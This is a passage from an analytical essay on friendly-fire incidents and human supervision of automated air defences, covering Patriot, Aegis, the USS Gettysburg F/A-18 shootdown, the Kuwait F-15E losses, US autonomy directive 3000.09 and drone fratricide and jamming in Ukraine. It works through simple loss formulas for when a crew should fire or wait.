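
In Iraq, a supervisor who made a fair number of mistakes would still have been worth having, but in the mass attack, one who wrongly stopped even one correct shot in 1,000 would do more harm than good. If missing a missile is ten times as bad as losing an aircraft, every limit in the last column falls to a tenth of its value.

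The case for leaving the machine alone therefore depends on its error rate staying low when the sky is crowded. If the rate rises so that the targets include ten friends instead of a tenth of one, as in the last row, the tolerable number of supervisor mistakes is 100 times higher. But a crowded sky also makes the supervisor's job harder, so the crew may become less able to provide a good veto as the need for one grows.

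Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as an example of the harm distrust can do. They say Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. This overstates what Aegis did. It could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had no correct identification to reject, although they did overlook accurate data.

### Bode and Watts on human control

Since the 2010s, diplomats and campaigners have argued about whether autonomous weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36, a British organisation, with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks.

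Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argued that air defence had already weakened the idea of meaningful human control. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied some of the best-known failures. Drone Wars UK, which co-published the report, cites an estimate in its 2021 summary of the same title that 89 states operate such systems.

Bode and Watts argue that as armed forces automated air defence one task at a time over decades, operators formally stayed in charge but had less time to decide, understood less about how the system chose its targets, and often had no independent way to check it. Bode (2021) writes that air defences have "incrementally diminished" meaningful control in specific decisions to use force. Bode and Watts think this also sets a precedent. If governments accept that an operator in this position is in control, they may accept the same limited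 role for people supervising future weapons.

Patriot fits the first part of this argument well. Hawley, who spent his career inside the system that Bode and Watts criticise from outside, also describes a gradual drift from operating to supervising. The same drift is harder to establish across 28 systems, because a catalogue can list a weapon's automatic modes, but public records rarely show how often crews use them or how closely they watch. Famous failures also provide little evidence of how often supervision works.

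Another reply is that people had more direct control in the past and still made fatal mistakes. The captain of Vincennes personally authorised the shot at Flight 655. In January 2020, in another of the cases Bode and Watts include, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators blamed a crew that had failed to realign its radar after moving and then fired without permission. On that account, the operator had too much freedom to fire. Bode and Watts could answer that he still lacked a reliable picture of the situation, which they consider essential to real control. But the remedy would then be better information and stricter authorisation, and less automation would not necessarily provide either.

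A commander can exercise control without checking every shot, by deciding where to place a battery, which kinds of target it may engage and when to turn on automatic mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the required degree of human control vary with the weapon and its use, which makes sense for a ship facing a dozen missiles. But decisions made in advance cannot correct a false track that appears later. The F/A-18 was shot down even though commanders had already introduced a precaution against that kind of mistake.

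Bode and Watts's argument is compatible with keeping automatic air defence. In a later submission to the British Parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts urged the government to acknowledge how widely armed forces already use weapons with autonomous functions, and to learn from their experience.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense set its own standard in November 2012 with *DoDD 3000.09*, a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that these systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, a definition that Patriot in automatic mode meets.

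Senior Pentagon officials must normally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before the weapons enter service. The 2012 directive exempted "human-supervised" weapons used in "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An exempt weapon had to be defending either an installation with people in it or the crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft that carried it. It could not select people as targets, and an operator had to be able to step in and stop an engagement.

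The exception covers situations with little time and many targets, which is when Hawley thinks people supervise worst. It exists because waiting for a person is also most dangerous then. These weapons are exempt only from the extra senior review, and must still allow appropriate human judgment and go through testing.

The ban on selecting people as targets offers little protection against fratricide, because a battery that fires at a friendly jet is aiming at what its software has classified as a missile or an enemy aircraft, even though there is a pilot inside. The wording also fits a Patriot battery guarding an air base, which is clearly defending an installation, better than one covering an advancing army.

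The US Department of Defense replaced the directive in January 2023. The new version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for "rigorous" checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and established training, doctrine and procedures. It also keeps the exception for local defence, but changes "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" and limits the exception to "materiel targets", meaning objects. It adds an exception for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, so an exception no longer depends on there being people to protect.

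Breaking Defense reported that the US Defense Department's updated directive on autonomy in weapons systems had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for approvals, ethical principles for AI and a new working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. A defence official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

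The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, noted that the Pentagon's new text still did not explain its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old text.

There is a decent argument for leaving the phrase open. A rule that gave operators at least 30 seconds for each target might be too lax for a quiet patrol and get the crew killed during a missile attack. But even a flexible standard needs a way to tell when a weapon fails it. The directive could, for example, require tests of how often crews stop mistaken shots and how many real attackers get through while they check. Without such tests, a programme can meet the standard by giving an operator a screen and a button, even if the operator rarely stops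 a mistaken shot.

Hawley compared the Pentagon's policy on autonomy to an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defences. In his experience, that requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems. He wrote in 2017 that officials and developers insisted they met it, even if that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

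International commitments have relied heavily on training. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-backed political declaration on military AI by October 2024. The declaration, issued in 2023, urges states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results give some reason to hope such training helps. But Patriot crews also need time to use what they have learned, and neither the declaration nor the directive sets a minimum time.

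## Crewed aircraft shot down during drone and missile attacks: the Red Sea and Kuwait, 2024 to 2026

A crew with enough time to check a target may still fail to check it. On 22 December 2024, over the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes Navy investigators as finding that sailors across the cruiser's group of ships had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident.

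Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the region for about a year. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) called it the most heavily redacted of four reports on mishaps during Truman's deployment.

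### From the air strikes to the second missile

Marine Corps Times gives the fullest timeline. It uses Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind Yemen, so the shooting falls late on 21 December.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Truman launches aircraft to strike Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | The Link 16 data network is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some of the strike jets to air defence |
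| Before 11:25 p.m. | The jets head back to the carrier, and Gettysburg's crew come to believe that all of them have landed |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two Super Hornets |
| 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly markings on a supposed enemy missile, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until about 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

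Fabey reported in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group spent several hours that evening defending itself against anti-ship cruise missiles and one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the ships and aircraft had shot down two missiles and two drones, and that more drones were reported in the air. Even counting those, this was a modest number of weapons for several hours. The group's own aircraft, returning at night on a changed plan, were probably harder to follow than the incoming weapons.

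The first Super Hornet had been refuelling other jets and was on its way in to land. Its two crew members saw a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone they had been looking for themselves. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and both survived.

About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second jet, which had recently refuelled from the tanker. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet's crew saw the explosion, then watched another missile launch and adjust course towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, put a hand on the ejection handle and waited one more second. The missile burned out and passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

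### How two returning jets became missiles

Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. It had entered the Red Sea on 18 December. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of fuel-supply ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. An official in the strike group told investigators that the group had never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

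The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes. Some of the sailors on watch in its combat information centre did not understand the timing, the aircraft's route home or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had written an air-defence briefing for the night, but the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit. Commanders then moved strike jets to air defence, so even a crew that knew the plan would have needed an update. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to say so.

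This took away much of the value of procedural identification, because a crew that doesn't know the plan cannot use it to recognise anyone.

The electronic evidence was also poor. Friendly aircraft normally report their own position and identity over the Link 16 network, but Gettysburg had lost the network repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The investigators listed a problem with those position messages among the ship's deficiencies. Business Insider adds that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the cruiser work with other units, which affected identification, tracking and weapons coordination.

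According to TWZ, crew members described "stale" IFF displays, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, replies that did not match the tracks in the Cooperative Engagement Capability (the network through which ships share radar measurements), and "spiral tracks". These faults were on the ship's side, so a Super Hornet could have answered every query correctly and still appeared on Gettysburg's screens as an unknown. The Tornado shot down in 2003, by contrast, probably had a dead transponder. After a trial in 2011, the Pentagon's testing office warned that faults in connecting Mode 5 to Aegis could lead crews to fire at the wrong aircraft, though nobody has shown that the 2024 faults were the same ones.

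Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) says the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. This figure is weak because the article doesn't name the account it comes from. The claim that the failures were frequent and intermittent is better supported. A system that works most of the time is in one way harder to supervise than one that has plainly failed, because the operator has to know whether it is working when they make a decision.

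Two more sources of information were weak at the same time. Gettysburg's own helicopter was landing, and the crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the missiles were fired. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane overhead, was having trouble with its radar. When a radar picks up an aircraft again after a gap in coverage, the system may start a new track, and an identity attached to the old one may not carry over.

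The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The Super Hornets appeared to them as unknown contacts, which they mistook for anti-ship missiles.

### What silence meant to the new watch

The table shows why it mattered that the new operators did not know about the fault. It gives the chance that a track is friendly when it does not answer an IFF query, assuming that enemy missiles never answer.

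| Crew's estimate before the query | 5% of friends go unanswered | Half of friends go unanswered | IFF is completely dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of friend or missile | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 1% chance of a friend | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |

In the top row, an operator who thinks IFF is working almost perfectly treats the lack of a reply as strong evidence of a missile and puts the chance of a friend at 5 per cent. If IFF is in fact missing half of all friends, the true chance is 33 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell them apart without knowing about the fault.

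In the bottom row, the crew think nearly all their aircraft have landed. Telling them about the IFF fault would hardly have helped, because they would still have put the chance that a contact was friendly at 1 per cent or less. The percentages are invented, but the false belief about the landings seems to have been at least as dangerous as the broken equipment. It was also easy to correct, because people on the carrier could count its jets.

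Each mistake also made the other harder to notice. A crew who believed that all the aircraft were aboard had no reason to doubt IFF when unknown tracks appeared, and as long as they trusted IFF, they had no reason to recount the aircraft.

### Warnings that did not stop the second shot

The investigators found that several people had noticed something was wrong. The lawyer saw the friendly markings at 11:25, and someone made the "Stop shooting at us" call. According to TWZ, the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. A helicopter crew that saw the missile flash overhead told investigators that nobody gave a warning before the launch.

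Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail. He wrote it months before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, one operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody labelled it "Vampire", the code word for an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not insist.

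Some of this agrees with what the Navy later released, including the missing Mode 5 replies, the trouble with Link 16 position messages and the helicopter landing. The stories about individual operators remain unconfirmed. If they are true, correct identifications reached the ship or its radio circuits by three separate routes, but none reached the captain in a form that made him stop.

Eyer also says that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before every missile launch and will not fire on a target that gives a valid reply. This safeguard works only if the reply reaches the system. Eyer says that the ship's command software was known to hold up three kinds of message (Mode 5 replies, Link 16 positions and electronic-warfare reports) and that nobody had told the crew. If so, one piece of software could simultaneously suppress three seemingly independent signs that an aircraft is friendly.

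The battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for the strike group's commander, ordered a cease-fire almost five minutes after the first report. Only an order within the first minute or so could have made a difference to the second jet, but the rest of the delay mattered for the third aircraft, which Gettysburg had also targeted. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stepped in to stop the second shot. He would have had roughly 60 seconds to hear of the first launch, doubt it and get an order through to the cruiser, while the network and radio circuits were working badly.

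### Automatic or ordered?

The evidence suggests that a person ordered the shot. The investigators referred to the captain's "decision to engage" and judged whether it was reasonable, which would make little sense if the computer had started the launch by itself. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that the "order to fire" was inappropriate. The ship also targeted the third aircraft but nobody fired, which is consistent with this reading.

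This evidence does not establish which Aegis setting the ship was using. The captain could have decided to engage by turning on an automatic mode and letting it run, though a separate decision for each shot is the more natural reading. If so, the Gettysburg case is closer to that of USS Vincennes in 1988, where the captain authorised the launch himself, than to the loss of the F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, where a launcher in automatic mode fired as soon as an officer made it ready.

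Automation still influenced the crew's decision to fire. According to Breaking Defense, the investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the information from the ship's technology. The equipment failed to identify friendly aircraft and showed them as unknown tracks, and the crew took the missing label as evidence that the aircraft were not friendly.

Eyer explains that the commander of a strike group exercises "command by negation", which means that subordinates act on their own authority unless he stops them. An operator has the same kind of supervisory control over a weapon in automatic mode. In the strike group, this control failed much as Hawley describes for automated weapons. A person aboard the ship had to authorise each shot, but that did not change how the commander supervised it.

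### Blaming the captain and blaming the equipment

The investigators mainly blamed the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

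U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, lists three causes: too little joint training between the cruiser and the group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that a subordinate who sees a mistake keeps speaking up until somebody acts. The summary does not mention equipment. The Aviationist goes further and says that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes malfunctions in the IFF and in the radar plane.

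That cannot be the whole explanation, because the investigators also cite the poor condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 in the passage condemning the captain's decision. A senior officer told reporters the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Another said the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up across the fleet.

But if the fleet-wide IFF fault were enough by itself to cause the shootdown, other ships with the same fault should have shot down jets too. More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and Business Insider describes Gettysburg's friendly-fire incident as the most serious of the Red Sea campaign. The cruiser's unfamiliarity with the group and its plans is the obvious candidate for an additional cause. The same reasoning applies to the Tornado shot down in 2003.

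The captain did not act unreasonably, given what he believed, by the crude formula for when to fire. If a missile that got through might kill 100 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill two aviators, firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a missile is above 2/(2 + 100), or about 2 per cent. He and his team believed the chance was far higher than that.

The formula compares only firing with holding fire, however. He could also have waited a few seconds and checked. Let *p* be the chance that the track is a missile, *M* the deaths if a missile gets through, *F* the deaths from shooting down a friend, and *d* the share of real missiles that the ship would fail to stop because it waited. If the check always reveals a friend, waiting is worthwhile when

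*p* × *d* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *F*.

With the same numbers of deaths, *d* must be below 2 per cent if the crew thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the target is a missile, and below 0.02 per cent if it is 99 per cent sure. So checking makes sense only when it adds almost no risk. The more certain a crew is, the less risk it will accept in order to check, and a crew that is wrongly convinced will see no reason to check again.

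This depends heavily on the investigators' finding that there was time. If the cruiser could have waited and still shot down a real missile, *d* was close to zero and the captain should have checked. The investigators had access to the ship's data and were well placed to judge. But they said that people across the whole group had enough information and time, not that the captain himself had both. Others in the group had the lawyer's observation and the carrier's count of its own aircraft, but the captain could not use either until somebody told him. Hawley's objection to the reprimand in 2003, that it rested on hindsight, applies here as well.

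Some senior officers accepted part of the blame, including Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation and wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. The Navy says it took action over the incident but has not published names or penalties. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, after what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. The aircrews had been so angry about the apparent lack of correction and accountability that their accounts reached social media before the report came out.

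Besides the software repairs, the Navy began 15 training initiatives. These do more to fix the failures on the cruiser than to make up for its lack of time with the group. Even with a good simulator, a crew that spends one day in seven with the aircraft it must recognise will have trouble learning their habits.

The Vincennes crew misreported correct data from its computers, whereas Gettysburg's displays failed to show that the jets were friendly, even though people elsewhere in the group knew or suspected it. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* found the 2024 shootdown more puzzling because Gettysburg had far better sensors and networks than Vincennes. More connections provide more evidence when they work, but they also give a crew more ways to misunderstand what its equipment shows.

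### A missed drone and a drone let through

Two incidents earlier in 2024 involved uncrewed aircraft. In one of them, in February, the German frigate Hessen, also protecting shipping in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone. The German defence ministry later said that the ship's crew had tried to identify the drone and that no ally had claimed it. A drone has no crew aboard to radio the ship, so the ship's crew has to ask whoever is flying it, who may be on another continent.

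According to Business Insider, the Reaper survived because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The defence failed to identify the drone correctly and then failed to hit it. The same malfunction would have let a hostile drone through. Accident statistics that count only lost aircraft would exclude this case, even though the decision to fire was as wrong as if the missiles had hit.

On 28 January 2024 a one-way attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. Early press reports, citing unnamed officials, said the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone due back at about the same time, which would have been the opposite error to fratricide. A later press account of the military's initial assessment said instead that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect it.

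The right fix depends on which account is correct. If the defenders saw the drone and presumed it was theirs, the base needed a better way to recognise its own drones, such as a coded reply or a stricter return route. If they never detected it, there was no track to identify, and neither an alert operator nor an automatic mode could have fired at it. People have often repeated the first version because it is a neater example of mistaken identity, but it rests on what unnamed officials said in the first days and should not count as an established case of an enemy drone mistaken for a friend.

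### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026 three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian missile and drone attacks. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members ejected and survived.

The term "air defences" in Central Command's statement could mean a missile battery or a fighter. Unnamed officials told the press that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. That would explain how three aircraft came down in one incident, but anonymous officials were also the source of the early story about Tower 22. The account of the lone pilot is therefore provisional, although it is confirmed that Kuwaiti fire brought down the jets.

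If the reports are right, a trained pilot mistook three allied jets for enemies, so the error was not a battery firing by itself or a supervisor failing to stop a machine. That seriously challenges the view that a human decision before each shot is enough to prevent fratricide. It is a starker example than Gettysburg, where faulty equipment had given the crew false information.

The press account does not give the facts needed to judge how much starker this case is. A fighter pilot also relies on a radar, an IFF interrogator and often a controller on the ground. If a controller or a data link identified the three aircraft to the pilot as hostile, identification had already failed before he fired. If he saw no sign of a friend because IFF was not working between the two air forces, the case resembles the Tornado shootdown. If he had correct information and fired anyway, or never queried the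 jets, the fault lies in his training, his orders or his judgement. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the last involves a failure of human judgement in the narrow sense.

The three shots are also weaker evidence than three separate mistakes would be, because the pilot may have made one judgement about the group and applied it to every aircraft, as crews commonly do with formations. In that case, a single error was enough to lose all three. Requiring a person to approve every shot therefore offers much less protection than it appears to, because someone who misidentifies the first target is likely to misidentify the next for the same reason.

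A second person with different information could help, but a controller looking at the same mislabelled tracks would add very little. Independent confirmation also takes time, which made the Air Force's shot-by-shot approval such a serious problem for Patriot in 2003. The delay is less dangerous when the target is an aircraft that has not attacked anyone than when it is a missile a minute from impact.

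The Kuwait case does not show that an automatic system would have done better. A battery working from the same bad tracks might also have fired, and it might have had more missiles ready than one fighter carries. Nor can the pilots' error rate be calculated from the three jets shot down, because nobody publishes how often a pilot looked again, recognised a friendly aircraft and held fire. A fair comparison would need the error rates of pilots and of automatic batteries facing the same mix of friendly jets, missiles and drones, with the same equipment out of order.

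## When most of the sky is small drones: Ukraine and after, 2022 to 2026

The jets over the Red Sea and Kuwait were large, few and equipped to answer an IFF query. Over the front line in Ukraine, most aircraft are small drones, and often nobody nearby can tell whose they are. Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator, says that a one-mile stretch of front may have more than 60 drones above it. Baker interviewed him for *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* about how Ukrainians disable their own drones. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Watling and Bronk (2024) of the British think tank RUSI report observing 1,000 to 1,300 Russian reconnaissance drones a day over Ukrainian positions in August 2023, some as far back as Kyiv.

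Conventional air-defence radars detect small drones poorly because they normally filter out slow objects to keep birds and other clutter from covering the screen. To see drones, a crew has to loosen the filter, which Watling and Bronk found produces many false returns and much extra work. The crew therefore has to establish that a return is a drone before trying to identify whose it is.

### Why aircraft IFF does not fit

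Weight makes it hard to solve the problem by giving every drone a transponder. *Small/Micro Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Transponder Survey* (Armistead, 2018) found eleven small sets that could use Mode 5. With encryption they weighed roughly 0.5 to 3 kilograms, compared with 5.4 kilograms for the usual set in a fighter. A DJI Mavic 3, a quadcopter popular with soldiers, weighs about 0.9 kilograms, so even the lightest of those sets would have increased its weight by about half.

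Transponders have since become lighter. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Is That Our "DOT"?* describes a Mode 5 model that weighs 190 grams, though many Mode 5 transponders need a separate encryption unit. The Russian state arms group Rostec (2025) claims a weight of at most 90 grams for a transponder that uses Russia's own identification system. Any transponder also drains the drone's battery. If a quadcopter uses 100 watts to hover and its transponder uses 10, its flight will be about 9 per cent shorter.

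The number of drones also makes it expensive to fit them all with transponders. The US Navy funded a miniature Mode 5 set because existing ones were too big and used too much power, and in 2024 it ordered 1,200 encryption units for the set, according to Navy STP (2026), a Navy technology programme. Ukraine says it made 2.2 million drones that year. Even a $500 transponder on each would have added $1.1 billion to their cost, much of it for drones that fly once.

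The enemy can also recover a transponder from a crashed drone. Mode 5 codes change every few seconds, but the transponder generates them from a secret key, so a captured set may keep giving correct replies until that key expires. Air forces seldom lose a jet intact over enemy territory, whereas drone units leave wrecks there every day. If 10,000 drones with transponders flew each day and 1 per cent came down intact in enemy hands, the enemy would get 100 chances a day to extract a key. Designers can make a transponder erase its key when opened, but this adds cost and weight.

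An IFF transponder can also make a drone more visible, as Yaroslav Honchar, head of the Ukrainian military technology organisation Aerorozvidka, acknowledges in Militarnyi's *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones*. This may matter little for a drone that already sends back video by radio, but it matters much more for one steered through a fibre-optic cable, because such a drone otherwise needs no radio signal.

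A unit that interrogates a drone also has to transmit. Watling and Bronk estimate that an enemy can detect most active radars from 50 per cent farther away than the radar can see, so a radar that picks up drones at 10 kilometres would reveal its position at 15. A transponder also doesn't help a soldier who has no interrogator, and on this front the person deciding whether to bring a drone down is often an infantryman with a gun.

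Rostec says its transponder works at up to 100 kilometres from the interrogator. But radio signals at IFF frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides distant low aircraft. If the interrogator's antenna is ten metres above flat ground, a drone 100 kilometres away would have to fly at least about 450 metres up to be in view. A drone at 20 metres would be hidden beyond about 31 kilometres. The transponder therefore seems better suited to reconnaissance drones that share the air with Russian jets than to attack drones just above the trenches. Honchar also saw the Russian project mainly as an attempt to keep aircraft and drones from getting in each other's way.

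Appearance does not help much either. DefenseMirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine* described confusion on both sides as small units acquired more fixed-wing drones and quadcopters. Units were shooting down drones from other units of their own army.

### Shooting at whatever comes close

Some Ukrainian soldiers have stopped trying to identify nearby drones. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarising interviews by Business Insider, reports that they sometimes see no choice but to shoot at any drone they spot, jam every radio-controlled one or cut the cable of a fibre-optic one. One soldier said that everybody in his unit carried scissors to cut the cables. Mykyta Rozhkov, of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Frontline Robotics, called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He thought the losses justified, saying that if something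 that looks like a drone is flying at you from less than 100 metres away, it may be better to bring it down.

The earlier threshold for firing, *F* / (*F* + *M*), gives the same answer. Suppose a hostile drone that gets through would kill one soldier, and an army would give up 1,000 drones to save that soldier. Measured in drones, *F* is 1 and *M* is 1,000, so the defenders should shoot whenever the chance that the drone is hostile is more than about 0.1 per cent. With a crewed aircraft, *F* includes the lives of the people aboard, so the threshold is much higher.

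But the soldier who shoots down a friendly drone sees only part of the harm. Its crew, a few kilometres away, may have been using it to find the gun that is shelling his trench, or to watch over another unit's retreat. The crew or the unit it was helping bears the loss, so shooting can be sensible for each soldier and still be bad for the army.

Some of these cases stretch the meaning of fratricide. The soldiers told Business Insider that they shot down some friendly drones by accident and others on purpose, because they knew the drone might be their own but decided not to take the risk. Better training in recognising drones would prevent the deliberate shootdowns only if soldiers could be almost certain of a drone's identity within a second or two.

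Nobody knows how many drones Ukraine loses this way. If soldiers can't tell the two sides' drones apart and bring down whatever they can reach, the friendly share of their kills will equal the friendly share of the drones within reach. If each side has the same number of drones within reach, half of those the soldiers bring down will be their own side's.

Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* reports a figure of this size from the developers of a Ukrainian identification system. They say that friendly jamming, air defence and interceptors accounted for up to 50 per cent of downed drones before their system arrived. The figure is a maximum, and it is unclear whether it is a share of all the drones Ukrainian troops brought down or of Ukraine's own losses. The developers also had a product to promote, but the simple calculation suggests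 that their claim is not absurd.

A similar figure exists for Israel. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden of the US Marine Corps said in May 2024 that 40 per cent of the drones Israel had knocked out were friendly, according to The War Zone's *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones* (2024). Other newspapers repeated the number from the same talk, so it rests on one officer's remark about another country's forces. Even if it is right, it does not show that Israeli crews were shooting blindly. If Israel's own drones far outnumbered hostile ones, a fairly low error rate could produce a high friendly share, as it did for Patriot in Iraq.

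Russian troops reportedly shoot down their own drones too. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* describes mobile fire groups that nobody had told about friendly flight paths, and soldiers who passed off the wrecks as Ukrainian to collect rewards. The outlet is Ukrainian and relies on other press reports and a Russian drone operators' channel, so this is weak evidence. If the account is true, Russia's count of enemy drones destroyed includes some of its own.

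### Jamming one's own side

A jammer floods a drone's frequency with noise, so that the drone can no longer pick out its operator's commands. This affects every drone on that frequency, whoever owns it. Zhluktenko gives the example of two types of large reconnaissance drone, the Russian Zala and the Ukrainian Shark, which use the same frequencies. When Ukrainians jam a Zala, they also jam any nearby Shark. Friendly jamming had recently affected Zhluktenko's own unit.

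Distance also makes friendly drones more vulnerable to their own side's jamming, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose a drone is 5 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a friendly jammer that transmits at the same power. The jammer's noise reaches the drone (5,000 / 500)² = 100 times more strongly than the operator's commands do. A Ukrainian drone has to pass close to Ukrainian jammers when it crosses the Ukrainian front line on its way to the enemy, and again if it returns.

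Panic makes the problem worse. Zhluktenko told Baker that frightened infantry sometimes jam every frequency their equipment covers. This may disable every radio-controlled drone in range, while shooting at the wrong drone destroys only one. Around three large Russian reconnaissance drones are usually in the air over Zhluktenko's sector, which is about three miles long. If each mile had 60 drones above it, a jammer strong enough to cover the sector could affect about 180 aircraft to stop those three. The soldier may never find out which drones the jammer brought down, since a drone that loses its link can crash far away.

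### The Switchblade

Jamming can also make a friendly drone look hostile. In January 2026 Ukrainian troops destroyed one of their own Switchblade 600s, an American-made attack drone that can circle before it strikes. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare known as "Flash", published a video of the incident and later clarified what had happened. He is the only source. According to his account in the Ukrainian outlet Новини Донбасу (Donbas News), this was the sequence:

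1. A Ukrainian crew launched the Switchblade at an important target.
2. Ukrainian jamming cut the crew's control of it.
3. The drone returned to a fallback point and began circling near Ukrainian positions.
4. A monitoring system wrongly marked it as hostile.
5. An interceptor crew took it for a V2U, a Russian attack drone, and sent interceptor drones, small drones used to destroy others in flight, to bring it down.

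Each event made the next more likely. A drone that circles over Ukrainian troops and isn't on any flight plan looks much like a Russian drone searching for a target. Once the track had a hostile label, the interceptor crew had a reason to see a V2U in an ambiguous shape.

It is not clear whether software or a person labelled the Switchblade hostile, but a person was apparently in charge of the interception and accepted the label. The crew that had launched the Switchblade presumably knew that it had lost contact and where the fallback point was. If they had warned the air-defence crews nearby, it might have been saved.

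Beskrestnov says that interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target while their commanders demand immediate results. The drones they destroy by mistake can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, he says that pilots often hesitate to attack an unfamiliar aircraft in case it is an expensive friendly one. That hesitation might let a new type of Russian drone through.

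### Messages, a shared map and small transponders

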